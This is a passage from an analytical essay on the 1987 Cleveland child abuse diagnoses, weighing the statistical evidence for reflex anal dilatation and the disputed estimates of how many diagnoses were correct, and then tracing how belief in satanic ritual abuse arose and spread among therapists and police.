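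The 0.7% is probably the fairest single estimate for the method that British doctors use, but it rests on two children and on the 8% of families who agreed to take part. RCPCH also noted that the researchers had not clearly defined the kinds of dilatation they counted. In addition, no one can be sure that volunteers' children are free of abuse. Hobbs and Wright mention a similar study in which some parents later admitted they had joined because they were worried about abuse.

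In 1989 a British study by Stanton and Sunderland in the *British Medical Journal* reported a much higher figure. About 14% of 200 children at three clinics showed RAD, although there was no reason to suspect abuse in any of them. Hobbs and Wright, who do not discuss this study, give a range of under 1% to 3.6% for earlier left-side studies. Part of the gap may arise because some examiners counted slight or brief openings that others ignored. If so, the false-positive rate depends partly on the doctor, and a specialist research team's low rate would understate the risk of a false positive with a doctor who counts more of these openings.

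### The Leeds comparison of 2014

Twenty-eight years after the first Leeds paper, Hobbs and Charlotte Wright, of the University of Glasgow, tried to supply the missing comparison. They searched the Leeds clinic's records from 1990 to 2007 for children who had specifically alleged anal abuse, and found 184, with an average age of eight. Their controls were 179 slightly younger children whom the clinic had examined from 1998 onwards for suspected physical abuse or neglect, excluding any whose report mentioned a concern about sexual abuse.

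RAD was present in 41 of the 184 children who alleged abuse (22%) and in none of the 179 controls. Two or more of the recognised anal signs were present in 43% of the children who alleged abuse and 1% of the controls. An allegation is not proof, but this was a real advance on the earlier Leeds papers because children were grouped by what they had said rather than by the appearance of the anus.

Hobbs and Wright give RAD a likelihood ratio of 40, but this figure depends heavily on how many controls they had. None of the 179 controls showed the sign, and 22.3% cannot be divided by zero, so they added one imaginary control child who did. This made the false-positive rate 1 in 180, or 0.56%, and 22.3 divided by 0.56 is about 40. Some such adjustment is normal when a group contains no cases, but with 400 controls and still no RAD, the same method would have given a ratio of about 90. If two of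 the 179 real controls had shown the sign, the ratio would have been about 20. Finding none in 179 is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, which would lower the ratio to about 13.

A larger worry is that the examiners knew why each child had come. Hobbs and Wright accept that a doctor may report an abnormal finding more confidently when the child has alleged anal abuse. They reply that the same staff examined both groups and were alert to hidden abuse in both, but a doctor who is equally skilled with every child may still interpret a doubtful observation differently after hearing an allegation. The clinic required a second doctor at the examination or a check of the photographs, but the paper does not describe these checks as blind. Hobbs had also promoted the sign since 1986 and, according to the paper, earned fees as an expert witness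 in child protection cases.

The choice of controls probably lowered the false-positive rate too. Hobbs and Wright excluded controls with conditions that might affect the anus, including severe chronic constipation, but listed no such exclusion for the children who alleged abuse. Constipation does not explain the main result, because only 15 of the 184 had a history of it. Five of those 15 had RAD, but so did 36 (21%) of the other 169. The exclusion matters more when a doctor applies the figures in an ordinary paediatric clinic, where constipated children are common, because the study cannot show how often they would test positive.

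Screening may also have removed some children with RAD from the control group. A clinic that takes RAD seriously will ask more questions about a child who shows it, and if the answers raised any concern about sexual abuse, that child could no longer serve as a control. Other possible errors would have raised the rate of RAD among controls. A few controls may have been abused without anyone knowing, and doctors may have been more willing to photograph children with visible signs, which would have made those children easier for the researchers to find.

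*Anal Findings in Children With and Without Probable Anal Penetration* (Myhre, Adams and colleagues, 2013), an American study, had different weaknesses. It reviewed the charts of 1,115 children seen at one centre for suspected sexual abuse, using a blinded design and criteria fixed in advance, and classed 198 as probable victims of anal penetration. Complete dilatation of the anus was significantly more common in that group. Hobbs and Wright object that the comparison group also consisted of suspected victims, some of whom had anal bruising or tears. But any abused children in the comparison group should have made the measured difference smaller than the true one.

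On this evidence, RAD is probably more common in children who have been anally abused, but how much more common is uncertain. Myhre and colleagues advise caution in interpreting RAD when the child has not clearly disclosed abuse.

The 2014 figures are also relevant to the six-year-old girl in Cleveland whose signs kept returning. Among the Leeds children who alleged abuse, RAD was nearly as common between a week and six months after the last reported incident (20%) as in the first week (22%). Two children had it more than six months afterwards. Finding RAD again after a month or two therefore gives a doctor very little reason to conclude that the child has been abused again.

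### What RAD adds at different base rates

A doctor who sees RAD wants to know how likely it is that the child has been abused. That probability can't be calculated from these studies alone, because the researchers chose how many abused and non-abused children to include, and the proportions in a clinic are different. As in the example of the tram passengers, it also depends on the base rate, which here is how common abuse is among the children the doctor examines.

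Suppose that 22% of children who have suffered anal abuse show RAD, as in Leeds, and that 1% of other children do. If 100 children in a group of 1,000 have been abused in this way, 22 of them will show the sign, and so will 9 of the other 900. So 22 of the 31 children with RAD, or 71%, have been abused. If the group has 5,000 children and 100 have been abused, 22 of them will still show the sign, but so will 49 of the other 4,900. The chance that a child with RAD has been abused then falls to 31%.

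The table repeats the calculation for three false-positive rates. The 3.6% rate is the top of the range Hobbs and Wright quote for left-side examinations, and the 14% rate is Stanton and Sunderland's figure.

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 96% | 71% | 31% |
| 3.6% | 6.1 | 86% | 40% | 11% |
| 14% | 1.6 | 61% | 15% | 3% |

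The base rate here is for anal abuse only. Surveys of adults suggest that slightly under 1% of people suffered anal penetration in childhood, so even 2% may be too high when nobody suspects that a child has been abused. The base rate for any sexual abuse is higher, but reflex anal dilatation is a less sensitive sign of it. In earlier studies, only 5–20% of children who reported sexual abuse in general had the sign.

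The table shows how the same sign can support a child's account and yet fail as a screening test. If a child has described anal abuse to a parent without prompting, and the doctor puts the chance of abuse at 50% before the examination, finding RAD raises it to 96%, or to 86% with the less favourable false-positive rate. A court could reasonably regard that as corroboration. The account and the sign are separate pieces of evidence here because the child spoke before the examination.

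A doctor who checked all 5,000 children for RAD would wrongly suspect the families of 49 and miss 78 of the 100 children who had been abused. Removing children because they showed RAD would therefore harm many innocent families and leave most of the victims where they were. A less drastic response might still be justified. Since a child with the sign would have a 31% chance of having been anally abused, a doctor who saw it would be right to take a careful history and ask what else was known about the family.

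In Cleveland, RAD was therefore much stronger evidence of abuse in a child referred because of an allegation than in one brought to an outpatient clinic with an ordinary complaint, but Higgs and Wyatt diagnosed abuse in either case.

The figures improve somewhat if doctors consider the whole anal and genital examination instead of RAD alone. *Is early detection of abused children possible?*, a systematic review of ways to identify abused children, gives a true-positive rate of 56% at best and a false-positive rate of 2%. If 2% of the children examined had been abused, about 36% of those who tested positive would have been abused. Even these figures probably overstate the examination's accuracy, because in one of the studies behind them, with 77 children, the team that decided who had been abused took the anal and genital findings into account. The examination was therefore partly checked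 against its own results.

### Several signs, or several children

RAD was the only physical sign in 18 of the 121 Cleveland cases, so a defender of the diagnoses could fairly argue that the doctors usually had more evidence than RAD alone. The Leeds results seem to support this argument, since only two of the 179 controls had more than one sign.

How much a second sign adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. In the Leeds study, RAD had a likelihood ratio of 40 and venous congestion, a purple discoloration around the anus, had one of 60. These ratios can be multiplied only if, among both abused and non-abused children, those with one sign are no more likely to have the other. The product would be 2,400, enough to make almost any suspicion a near certainty. But relaxed muscles or the child's position might produce both signs, and a doctor who has seen one may look harder for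 the other. Hobbs and Wright found a ratio of 39 for having more than one sign, no higher than for RAD alone, though that category also included weaker combinations.

Some of the accompanying signs are weak evidence of abuse on their own. Estimates of how many non-abused children have venous congestion range from 1% to 34%. The latest American consensus, *Interpretation of medical findings in suspected child sexual abuse* (Kellogg, Farst and Adams, 2023), lists venous congestion, anal fissures and redness among findings that commonly have causes other than trauma or sexual contact.

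The share of patients found to have an injury can depend heavily on what the examiner counts as one. Kellogg and colleagues reviewed studies of young people examined soon after an alleged assault, and the share with an injury ranged from 14% to 85%. Paediatricians at the low end examined children of all ages and used a strict list of injuries. Nurses at the high end examined teenage girls, applied a dye to the skin and counted redness and swelling. The patients differed too, so differences between examiners do not explain the whole gap. Still, two doctors who both report "positive findings" may mean very different things.

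The same problem arises with siblings. Suppose a doctor finds RAD in 14% of non-abused children. If the errors are independent, the doctor will find it in both of two non-abused siblings in about 2% of such families, and the two findings together will seem like strong evidence of abuse. If the first finding leads the doctor to expect the second, or if the siblings share some harmless cause, the figure could be as high as 14%.

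More than half of the Cleveland children were siblings or contacts of others in the group. A second diagnosis in the same family is weak support for the first if the examiner already knows the history or the first doctor's opinion. An examiner who knew neither would have provided a much better check.

### Why a normal examination proves little

Irvine, the police surgeon, made the opposite mistake by treating a normal examination as a reason to reject an allegation. With the Leeds rate and a false-positive rate of 1%, the absence of RAD lowers the probability that a child suffered anal abuse only from 50% to 44%.

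Injuries also heal. RCPCH describes two studies in which McCann and colleagues followed genital injuries in 239 girls and found that most left little or no trace. Many superficial injuries disappeared within days. Some abuse, such as touching, may never cause an injury.

The clearest evidence comes from Amsterdam, where a day-care worker confessed to abusing dozens of very young children. *Physical symptoms in very young children assessed for sexual abuse* (Vrolijk-Bosschaart, Brilleslijper-Kater and colleagues, 2017) reports on 54 confirmed victims, with a median age of about three. The man had admitted abusing all of them, and police had found images of 27, so confirmation did not depend on the children's words or on medical signs. None of the 54 had a sign of recent or healed injury, so the examinations could not have confirmed the abuse of any of them. This does not show that a prompt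 examination is pointless, because doctors saw the children more than a year after the last abuse on average, and only 17 had suffered anal or vaginal penetration.

*Diagnosis of Child Sexual Abuse* (Csorba, Atas Elfrink and Tsikouras, 2024) puts the share of normal examinations at 90–95%. In Leeds, 74% of the children who alleged anal abuse had at least one sign. The results differ partly because Hobbs and Wright selected children who alleged this kind of abuse. They also counted redness and venous congestion, which many other doctors would not treat as abnormal. A parent who hears that a child's examination was "abnormal" needs to know which signs the doctor counts as abnormal.

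### Current guidance

The main British guidance is RCPCH's *Physical signs of child sexual abuse (Purple Book)*, now revised and available online. Chapter 5, on anal signs, covers comparisons that were missing in 1987. It reviews how common dilatation is in abused and non-abused children, and which anal signs appear in constipated children when doctors have excluded abuse.

In the 2015 edition, RCPCH called RAD "dynamic anal dilatation". According to a summary by Vrolijk-Bosschaart and colleagues, RCPCH classed the evidence as limited but said doctors should consider sexual abuse if they saw the sign when no stool was present. NHS Scotland's *Medical Findings in Suspected Child Sexual Abuse* (2019), a form that doctors use to record and review cases, lists RAD among findings that some studies have associated with abuse. If stool is present, the doctor should examine the child again after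 the bowels are empty. The form lists RAD separately from bruises and deep tears, which it classes as highly suggestive of abuse even if the child has said nothing.

American specialists are more sceptical. Kellogg and colleagues list reflex dilatation as normal, and unrelated to any disclosure of abuse, if it occurs when a doctor pulls on the surrounding tissue or puts the child in certain positions. Doctors elicit RAD by parting the buttocks, so this category covers much of what the Leeds method would detect. But they record "no expert consensus" on an anus that opens completely and at once in a child with no constipation, soiling, sedation or neuromuscular disorder.

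American and British doctors are partly describing different observations because they examine children in different positions. An American doctor who often uses the knee-chest position will see the anus open in many healthy children, while a British doctor who examines children lying on one side will see this in few. Under either country's guidance, reflex anal dilatation (RAD) without other evidence of abuse would not justify the unqualified diagnosis that Higgs and Wyatt gave.

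German and Greek doctors have reached a similar position. Csorba and colleagues call reflex anal dilatation (RAD) "potential—but not definitive" evidence, particularly if the opening is wider than 2 cm and there is no stool. They add that doctors now regard many findings once taken for signs of abuse as normal variations, a change that led a Texas doctor to withdraw his trial testimony.

In November 2022 Kellogg and colleagues asked the 642 members of an American society of child abuse doctors for their views on the disputed findings. Of the 113 who replied, 75 thought that an immediate opening of 2 cm or more, with no medical explanation, was of possible but unclear significance. Another 24 thought it was not significant, eight found it concerning, and one considered it highly suggestive of abuse.

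## How many of the Cleveland diagnoses were right

Some of the 121 diagnoses were right and some were wrong, but nobody has produced a reliable count. Defenders of the two doctors have estimated that 70% to 90% were correct, while critics usually point to the 98 children who went home. Neither side's evidence can support a precise figure. The best-known estimate, 80%, comes from one line in a Treasury official's note.

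### Returns home, court findings and settlements

A court that sent a child home had decided that the council had not proved its case or that the child would be safe enough there. It could decide either without ruling out abuse. Some courts ordered supervision or further medical examinations for children they sent home, which they would have had little reason to do if they had fully cleared the family.

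*Child abuse scandal resurfaces* (Streeter, 1997) reported that *The Death of Childhood*, a Channel 4 documentary shown in May 1997, supported the doctors by claiming that the courts had found 93 of the 121 children to be at risk of abuse. Streeter also wrote that all but 27 of the children went home. If both numbers are right, at least 66 children went home although a court had found them to be at risk, so the return figures are poor evidence that the diagnoses were wrong. The 93 findings are not good evidence that the diagnoses were right either, because a child can be at risk from violence or neglect without having been sexually abused.

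Levene (1997), reviewing the documentary in *LAST NIGHT*, wrote that several of the families included a convicted sex offender and that 25 of the 98 children who went home were later referred to social services again. A referral shows only that someone was concerned, and some of these families had been well known to social workers before 1987, so they might have been referred again anyway. Levene found the testimony persuasive but was troubled by who was missing. Bell and Irvine had refused to be interviewed, and Higgs and Wyatt's employers had discouraged them from taking part.

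The lawsuits show little about how many of the diagnoses were right. UnHerd's *How the Cleveland scandal silenced children* (2023) reports that 27 families sued the health service, the council and individual doctors, and that the out-of-court settlements cost £1 million, or about £37,000 a family. No court ruled on the diagnoses in those cases. Families had also planned to sue for assault, and a hospital might have to pay for the way its doctors examined a child even if the diagnosis was correct. In 2007 Liam Donaldson, who had been the region's medical officer during the crisis, said that mistakes had been made, but his statement does not indicate how many.

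UnHerd is wrong to say that nobody was convicted. Bell, the doctors' fiercest critic in Parliament, counted four successful prosecutions himself.

### The paediatricians' 90%

The highest estimate came from 11 consultant paediatricians in north-east England. In a statement to *The Guardian* in February 1989, they wrote that most of the children, "quite possibly 90 per cent", had been abused. According to Hansard, Bell replied in the Commons that Nigel Speight, who wrote the statement, had admitted to seeing no medical records, and that at least five of the 11 knew nothing of events in Cleveland. Wyatt had presented facts and figures that seemed to justify the diagnoses at a meeting where the draft was discussed, so the estimate was partly the diagnosing doctors' own assessment of their work.

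The other six did know some of the cases. They included the three colleagues who had disagreed with Higgs about six children in the summer of 1987. Another signatory had diagnosed abuse in a seven-year-old jointly with Higgs, then told a case review a month later that there was no conclusive medical evidence.

These doctors may have thought that all seven children belonged to the remaining 10%. But Bell said that many parents were encouraged to ask the consultants about their own children, and that all who did were told their family was not in the 90%. Ten per cent of 121 is only 12 children, so if more than a few families asked, either the estimate or some of the reassurances must have been wrong. Bell was campaigning for the parents, so his account is hardly neutral, though the examinations he described were specific and dated. We also can't estimate how many of the other diagnoses were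 mistaken from these seven children, who are too few and unlikely to be typical.

### Where the lower figures come from

The 80% figure sounds more independent. On 5 July 1988, the day before the government published the inquiry report, the Treasury official R. B. Saunders wrote to John Major, then the minister in charge of public spending. He said the health department had told the Treasury about "an independent medical assessment" that found the diagnoses correct in at least 80% of the 121 cases. His note is in *Lord Justice Butler Sloss Report on Child Protection*, a Treasury file that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has put online. The government released the file in 2014, according to its catalogue. Saunders did not name the assessors or say whether they had examined the children or only read their medical notes.

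UnHerd gives another figure, 70–75%, from a confidential dossier that the regional health authority sent to the health ministry in 1988. The dossier may be the report that the authority produced that October on what it had done since the inquiry. When a parliamentarian later asked where the public could find that report, the government replied that it was not available (Parallel Parliament). The 1997 documentary gave a figure of "at least 70 per cent", which Streeter attributes to independent experts guided by the health department. All these figures could come from a single assessment, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

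The assessment that Saunders had heard about may have come from the panel of outside consultants that the regional health authority set up in 1987. In *Child sexual abuse: principles of good practice*, Kolvin, Steiner and colleagues (1988) mention their recent experience of giving second opinions in Cleveland. The seven were paediatricians and child psychiatrists, including Jane Wynne, whose method Higgs had adopted. If they made the assessment, it was not fully independent on the main point in dispute. It would be better evidence if the psychiatrists had based their opinions on interviews and family histories.

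The question the assessors answered also matters, because the main dispute was over what the signs meant, not whether Higgs had seen them. Suppose a second doctor who trusts the same signs confirms 80% of the diagnoses in abused children and the same share in children who were not abused. That doctor will confirm about 80% of the 121 diagnoses whether 100 of the children had been abused or only ten.

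Reflex anal dilatation (RAD) was the only physical sign in 18 cases. An assessor who rejected all 18 could still have judged 80% of the diagnoses correct by accepting other disputed signs in the remaining 103.

Better evidence may survive in the National Archives, whose *Inquiry into Child Abuse in Cleveland 1987* lists 299 files, including copies of social services files on the children. Researchers with access to them could separate the cases in which somebody had raised a concern before the examination from those that began with a physical sign. They might still be unable to say how many diagnoses were right. In 1989 the regional health authority's general manager, whom Bell quoted, said the precise figure would never be known, partly because the recorded medical evidence was weak.

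### What an 80% success rate would imply

Even if the defenders' figures are right, the doctors made many mistakes. Higgs and Wyatt examined 165 children and diagnosed abuse in 121. If 80% of those diagnoses were correct, 97 were right and 24 were wrong. At most 68 children had not been abused: the 24 who were wrongly diagnosed and the 44 who were not diagnosed. The false-positive rate would therefore be at least 24 out of 68, or 35%. It would be higher if the doctors missed abuse in any of the 44.

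| Share of diagnoses said to be right | Right | Wrong | Lowest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 109 | 12 | 21% |
| 80% | 97 | 24 | 35% |
| 70% | 85 | 36 | 45% |

For 80% of the diagnoses to be right, at least 97 of the 165 children examined (59%) must have been abused. The Centre of expertise on child sexual abuse, a British body that advises professionals, estimates that one in ten children are abused before the age of 16, according to its deputy director, Glinski (2024), in *Setting the story straight on Cleveland*. A much higher rate is likely among children whom social workers already suspected had been abused, and among their siblings, but it is harder to believe among children who came to a clinic with an ordinary medical complaint.

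Public disbelief was a poor argument against the doctors. A review of the inquiry report in the London Review of Books objected to the disbelief about some of Higgs's diagnoses, and pointed out that some men plan abuse for years and marry to get access to children. That is a good reason to investigate a case that sounds unlikely, but it does not show how many of the Cleveland cases involved abuse of this kind.

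### The Treasury note and the charge of a cover-up

The journalist Beatrix Campbell published her first book on the case in 1988. In *Secrets and Silence* (2023), she argues that ministers knew most of the diagnoses were right and let Parliament believe otherwise, because it was "more important to save money than save children".

The Treasury file supports part of this. Saunders gave Major the 80% figure for correct diagnoses and copied the note to the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson. The draft statement to Parliament omitted the figure. Major then endorsed Thatcher's proposal to express regret to "the innocent parents", which would draw attention to the families in which the diagnoses were wrong.

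The evidence that cost was the motive is weaker. Saunders advised Major not to join Lawson in asking for stronger words about false diagnoses, and called the subject "dangerous territory for us to get into". He pointed out that Butler-Sloss had avoided judging the diagnoses, and he relayed the 80% figure. He added that comments on the subject were "liable to be turned back on us later as bids for extra expenditure".

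According to Campbell's summary, "the truth" might lead to those bids. But Saunders wrote about comments, and the comment under discussion was Lawson's. Saunders may have feared that if Treasury ministers spoke strongly about protecting families from mistakes, other departments would ask for money to do it. Or he may have meant, as Campbell thinks, that admitting to so much abuse would be expensive. Either way, he was discouraging Major from suggesting that the diagnoses were mostly wrong.

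It is not obvious why the health department would have wanted to suppress the figure to save money. Money was tight. UnHerd reports that two days before the government announced the inquiry, Thatcher said "no" when asked if she would provide extra funds for the rising number of referrals. But a year later the draft statement included a promise to pay 70% of £10 million in training spending, and Saunders told Major that the statement raised no specific points about public expenditure. The department had also pressed Major for training money before the inquiry reported, in a letter headed *Training Support Programme*, and evidence of widespread abuse would have helped its case. However, the department drafted the statement, and there is no explanation in the Treasury note of why it left the figure out.

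Campbell also complains in an earlier account, *For a Day in July 2014…*, that the inquiry's only evidence about abusers came from Ralph Underwager, an American who regularly testified for accused people. Underwager later told a Dutch paedophile magazine that paedophiles should boldly affirm what they choose. This is a serious objection to him as a witness, but it doesn't show whether anyone had abused a particular child in Cleveland.

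### Supporters, critics and the children as adults

Campbell's conclusion has gained influential support. Glinski accepted it in February 2024. That November, McFarlane, England's most senior family judge, told radiologists in his talk *Suspected Physical Abuse of Children* that he had previously understood that misdiagnosis caused the crisis. He now spoke of a "continuing false belief" that the children had not been abused. In *The wrong lessons*, an article for a campaign group, Hayton presents the 80% assessment as fact. All three rely on Campbell for the new evidence, and none identifies the assessors. In his later *Katherine Gieve Memorial Lecture*, McFarlane praised the inquiry's appraisal of the evidence and did not repeat the claim.

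Two of the people involved in the crisis have also defended the diagnoses. In 1997 Richardson, the council's former child abuse consultant, called the 121 children "the tip of the iceberg" (The Independent). She and Bacon, a psychologist who worked with some of the children, argue in a medical journal paper, *Management of child sexual abuse* (2021), that a general misunderstanding of Cleveland still affects how professionals deal with abuse. Bacon had direct knowledge that few other commentators have, but both were judging events in which they had taken part. The journal describes their roles in a footnote but lists no competing interests.

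Critics have focused on the test. spiked's *Don’t let them rewrite the Cleveland debacle*, published before Campbell's 2023 book, says that Higgs tried it on her own children, found nothing, and concluded that a positive result in any other child must mean abuse. If so, her own children were far too few for a comparison. This is a strong objection to her certainty, but an individual diagnosis could still be right even if the test was unreliable.

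The woman whom Campbell calls Minnie says Higgs was right about her. When she was ten, her brother said their stepfather was abusing children in the family, and Higgs examined her and found signs of rape. She contacted Campbell at 40 and has since read her social services records. According to UnHerd, she describes Higgs as "my saviour". Her account is a reason not to dismiss all the diagnoses. But her case began with her brother's statement, so it is weak evidence about children in whom nobody suspected abuse until a doctor saw a sign.

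Campbell also describes a father with previous convictions for sexual offences. He confessed to abusing his children, then retracted the confession, and still got custody of them. He was later investigated again, this time because of an account of abuse rather than physical signs.

Only a few of the 121 children have spoken publicly, and no one followed up the whole group. Those who were abused may be more willing than those who were not to approach a journalist known for defending the doctors. Some who were very young in 1987 may remember nothing.

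### Being right and having good reason to be certain

A diagnosis could be correct even if Higgs had no good grounds for certainty. Suppose she found RAD in a child with constipation and diagnosed abuse, and the child confirmed the abuse 20 years later. She would have been right, but in 1987 she could not have told this child from one she had misdiagnosed. Conversely, a social worker might have had good reason to suspect a convicted offender who had not touched his children.

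If a later review confirmed the 80% figure, the doctors' suspicions would look much more reasonable than many people thought in 1987, but it would not show that they were right to announce a firm diagnosis before anyone had looked into the family. At that level of accuracy, removing all 121 children would have meant taking about 24 who had not been abused to protect about 97 who had. Some people would accept that for a few days if the children were in immediate danger, but fewer would accept it for weeks without contact with their parents.

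Neither doctor could have identified those 24 children from the signs. Social workers might have identified some of them by making enquiries before applying for an order. They could also have found a conviction or an earlier allegation, and so had a much stronger case for removing a child in danger.

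## How belief in satanic ritual abuse formed and spread

The Cleveland diagnoses began with physical signs, and few of the children had complained of anything. The ritual abuse cases of the same years started when adults in therapy, and then young children under questioning, described groups of devil-worshippers who raped children and killed babies. Within about ten years, police officers, therapists and social workers in several countries had come to believe these groups existed. Investigators never found one on the scale alleged, though they found a few adults who had used devils and ceremonies to frighten the children they were abusing.

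### *Michelle Remembers* and recovered memory

The story of satanic ritual abuse took its modern form in *Michelle Remembers* (1980), by the Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his patient Michelle Smith, whom he later married. In therapy, Smith came to believe that her mother had tortured her in satanic rituals when she was five. In the book, Satan appears in person, and the Virgin Mary helps drive him away. Mary also removes the marks from Smith's body, which is the book's explanation for why she had none. Smith's father and two sisters contradicted her account. A school yearbook photograph from November 1955 shows her apparently healthy at a time when, according to the book, she was a prisoner in a basement.

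Tales of satanic cults had circulated earlier. In *The Satan Seller* (1972), the American evangelist Mike Warnke claimed to have led 1,500 satanists before his conversion, a story that an evangelical magazine later exposed as false. Smith's story was more useful to therapists because it featured a patient who had forgotten everything and a doctor who helped her remember. Pazder, who coined the term "ritual abuse", later lectured to police officers and had advised on more than 1,000 cases by 1990.

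Practitioners of recovered-memory therapy believed that people repress memories of severe abuse and that a therapist can bring these memories back, often through hypnosis or dreams. In *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992), the FBI agent Kenneth Lanning described how memories of cults typically emerged. A woman sought help for some other problem, such as an eating disorder or heavy drinking. Her therapist hypnotised her, sometimes without meaning to, and often diagnosed multiple personality disorder, in which a person seems to have several identities. She gradually recalled a cult that often included her parents.

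She may not have been lying. The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz told Lanning that people can acquire false memories from dreams, films, books and other patients' stories, and most efficiently from hypnosis. The memories are hazy at first, but patients often come to defend them vigorously when other people support them. Some listeners thought nobody could fake so much distress, but a false memory can be as distressing as a true one to someone who believes it.

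Bennet Braun, a psychiatrist who ran a unit for dissociative disorders in Chicago, was an early advocate of the belief. At a 1987 conference on multiple personality in Chicago, at least four papers, including one Braun co-wrote, dealt with patients who reported satanic cults. By 1994 he had stopped lecturing on the subject. According to Deseret News' *Study finds little proof of satanic abuse* (1994), he had treated more than 200 such patients and could show that about 10% of the stories were untrue. He thought another 20% were probably true because their details fitted together, though he could not prove it. But a coherent story is weak evidence if patient and therapist have worked on it together for years. In 1997 a former patient, who said her treatment had convinced her she had belonged to a cult, settled a lawsuit against Braun, a colleague and the hospital for $10.6 million.

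### Seminars, handouts and television

In early 1983, police began asking Lanning about such cases. He ran a national seminar on them at the FBI Academy in February 1985, and other organisations held conferences in Washington, Sacramento and Chicago later that year. By then the McMartin Preschool case in California had made the allegations national news. The meetings were a reasonable response to cases that nobody understood, but they also gave investigators from different states a shared idea of what they might find.

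Many police seminars followed, often with the same speakers. They covered heavy metal music, fantasy games, graffiti and damaged graves alongside child abuse and human sacrifice. Lanning noticed that the parts anyone could verify made the rest seem documented too. Officers who would normally check a source accepted unsigned handouts, photocopied them and passed them on. Hurst and Marsh describe their training manual, *Satanic Cult Awareness*, as a compilation of material from several investigators across the country. An officer with two such manuals might think he had two independent sources even if both had copied the same handout.

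Television spread the belief to the wider public. In 1987 the presenter Geraldo Rivera told a national audience that there might be more than a million satanists in the United States, linked in a secret network. Therapists, social workers, churches and police used recordings of such programmes to persuade others.

The idea also spread through conferences in Britain. Barrister Blogger's *Satanic Abuse* (2015) says that evangelical Christians took part in them enthusiastically, and dates most British cases to between 1988 and 1992. Social workers in Nottingham, who had dealt with a family in which the abuse was real and terrible, became the theory's most important professional advocates. In the Netherlands, Jonker and Jonker-Bakker published a case study of alleged ritual abuse in 1991.

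Many of these professionals had no religious reason to believe in satanic cults, but they had recently learned that society had ignored incest and did not want to repeat the mistake. During the 1970s people had slowly accepted that most abusers are relatives or acquaintances, and Lanning suggested that belief in satanists appealed to them because it brought back the simpler idea of the dangerous stranger. The belief could also relieve parents of guilt. Some told him that the cult had lookouts everywhere, so they could not have caught it by visiting the nursery unannounced.

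Believers thought their best evidence was that people who had never met told the same story. Lanning thought the number of matching stories was the main reason to doubt them, since so many people could hardly have committed so many murders in secret. People can also tell the same story because they have read the same books. In one case, satanic crime experts vouched for a woman who falsely claimed to be a deaf-mute 15-year-old who had escaped from a cult after three years. She was 27, could hear and speak, and had made at least three similar false reports. Her account matched what the experts believed about satanists because she had read the experts' books while in mental hospitals.

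### Why a list of indicators always finds cases

At one national conference, Lanning watched more than 100 people copy down a list of 29 "Symptoms Characterizing Satanic Ritual Abuse" in preschool children. One symptom was a preoccupation with urine and faeces, which is normal in a four-year-old.

If each of the 29 symptoms occurred independently in one in ten children who had never been abused, then in a nursery of 60 such children, about 34 would have three or more symptoms and only about three would have none. Real symptoms tend to occur together, so fewer children might have three, but an anxious or unhappy child could easily have ten and look like a very strong case. Anyone who uses the list at a new nursery will therefore find children who seem to fit it, whether or not anybody there has abused them.

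The list would be useful only if the symptoms were much more common in ritually abused children than in other children. To measure this, researchers would have needed a group of children known to have been abused by a cult, and nobody had one. The comparison group would also have had to include children abused in other ways, who may have nightmares and fears too.

An investigation can also create the symptoms. A child whom adults keep questioning about devils may start having nightmares about them, and a frightened parent who has read the list of symptoms will notice every nightmare. If the interviewer then asks about the other items on the list, the child may agree to some of them. This contamination can lead children in two distant towns to give matching accounts if their interviewers have used the same list.

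Lists of satanic holidays worked in the same way. The handouts Lanning collected listed anywhere from 8 to 110 dates. Eight dates cover about 2% of the year, so a crime on one of them would be a mild coincidence, but 110 dates cover 30%. Some handouts added that satanists might celebrate several days early or late. Allowing even one day either side of 110 dates could cover up to 330 days, or 90% of the year.

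Some experts treated a lack of evidence as a sign of satanists. When a therapist pointed out that a town supposedly full of satanic murderers had almost no violent crime, a police specialist replied that the lack of crime was how one could tell satanists were involved.

### Lanning's guide for investigators

Lanning had studied sexual crimes against children at the FBI since 1981, and he tended to believe the first stories of ritual abuse he heard. By 1992 police had consulted him on several hundred cases. He knew of none in which anyone had found the body of a murder victim, even after major excavations where witnesses said the bodies lay. Believers said the cult disposed of its victims in portable ovens or hid them beneath other people's coffins. Lanning replied that hiding a body is easier than removing every trace of a bloody killing.

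Some speakers made the equally implausible claim that satanists were sacrificing 50,000 missing children a year. The United States had about 23,000 murders a year in total, and the best estimate of child abductions by strangers of the kind people usually imagine was 200 to 300 a year. A conspiracy of that size would also have needed thousands of members who never quarrelled, confessed or informed on one another for a lighter sentence.

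These arguments are strong against a national network but weaker against a small group, and Lanning accepted that two or three people might kill in a ritual and escape notice. He wrote that he could not identify one documented satanic murder in the United States, but he counted only killings that at least two people had planned rationally and mainly to fulfil a satanic ritual. This definition excluded lone killers and the mentally ill.

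Lanning's guide gave his judgement as an experienced adviser. It was not a systematic study, and he did not count how the cases turned out. Police presumably consulted him when they were stuck, so his cases may have been harder to prove than most. He also believed that most people who alleged ritual abuse had suffered some kind of abuse or trauma, which they remembered in a distorted form. He had no data for this, and many believers and sceptics disagreed with him. His practical advice, which does not depend on that belief, was that investigators should listen to the person, look for evidence of ordinary crimes and ignore the theology. He worried that some abusers were escaping punishment because nobody could prove they were satanists.

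Lanning thought the amount of proof required should depend on what someone intends to do. A therapist might need none to help a patient. Judith Herman, a Harvard psychiatrist, said similarly in Deseret News that therapists should neither dismiss a patient's claim of ritual abuse nor pretend to know the real story. But when a therapist trains other professionals or goes to the police, other people may lose their children or their liberty as a result.

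### The survey behind the 12,000 accusations

The US government paid for the most ambitious attempt to check the claims. For *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, Goodman, Qin and colleagues sent postcards asking clinicians and public agencies across the country how many cases they had encountered that involved ritual or religion. They then sent a detailed questionnaire to everyone who reported at least one.

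| | Psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers | Police, prosecutors and social services |
|---|---|---|
| Postcards sent | 19,272 | 21,605 |
| Usable replies | 6,910 (36%) | 4,655 (22%) |
| Reported at least one case | 2,136 | 1,079 |
| Reported more than 100 cases | About 30 | About 24 |
| Usable questionnaires | 720 | 266 |
| Ritual cases described | 1,061 | 412 |

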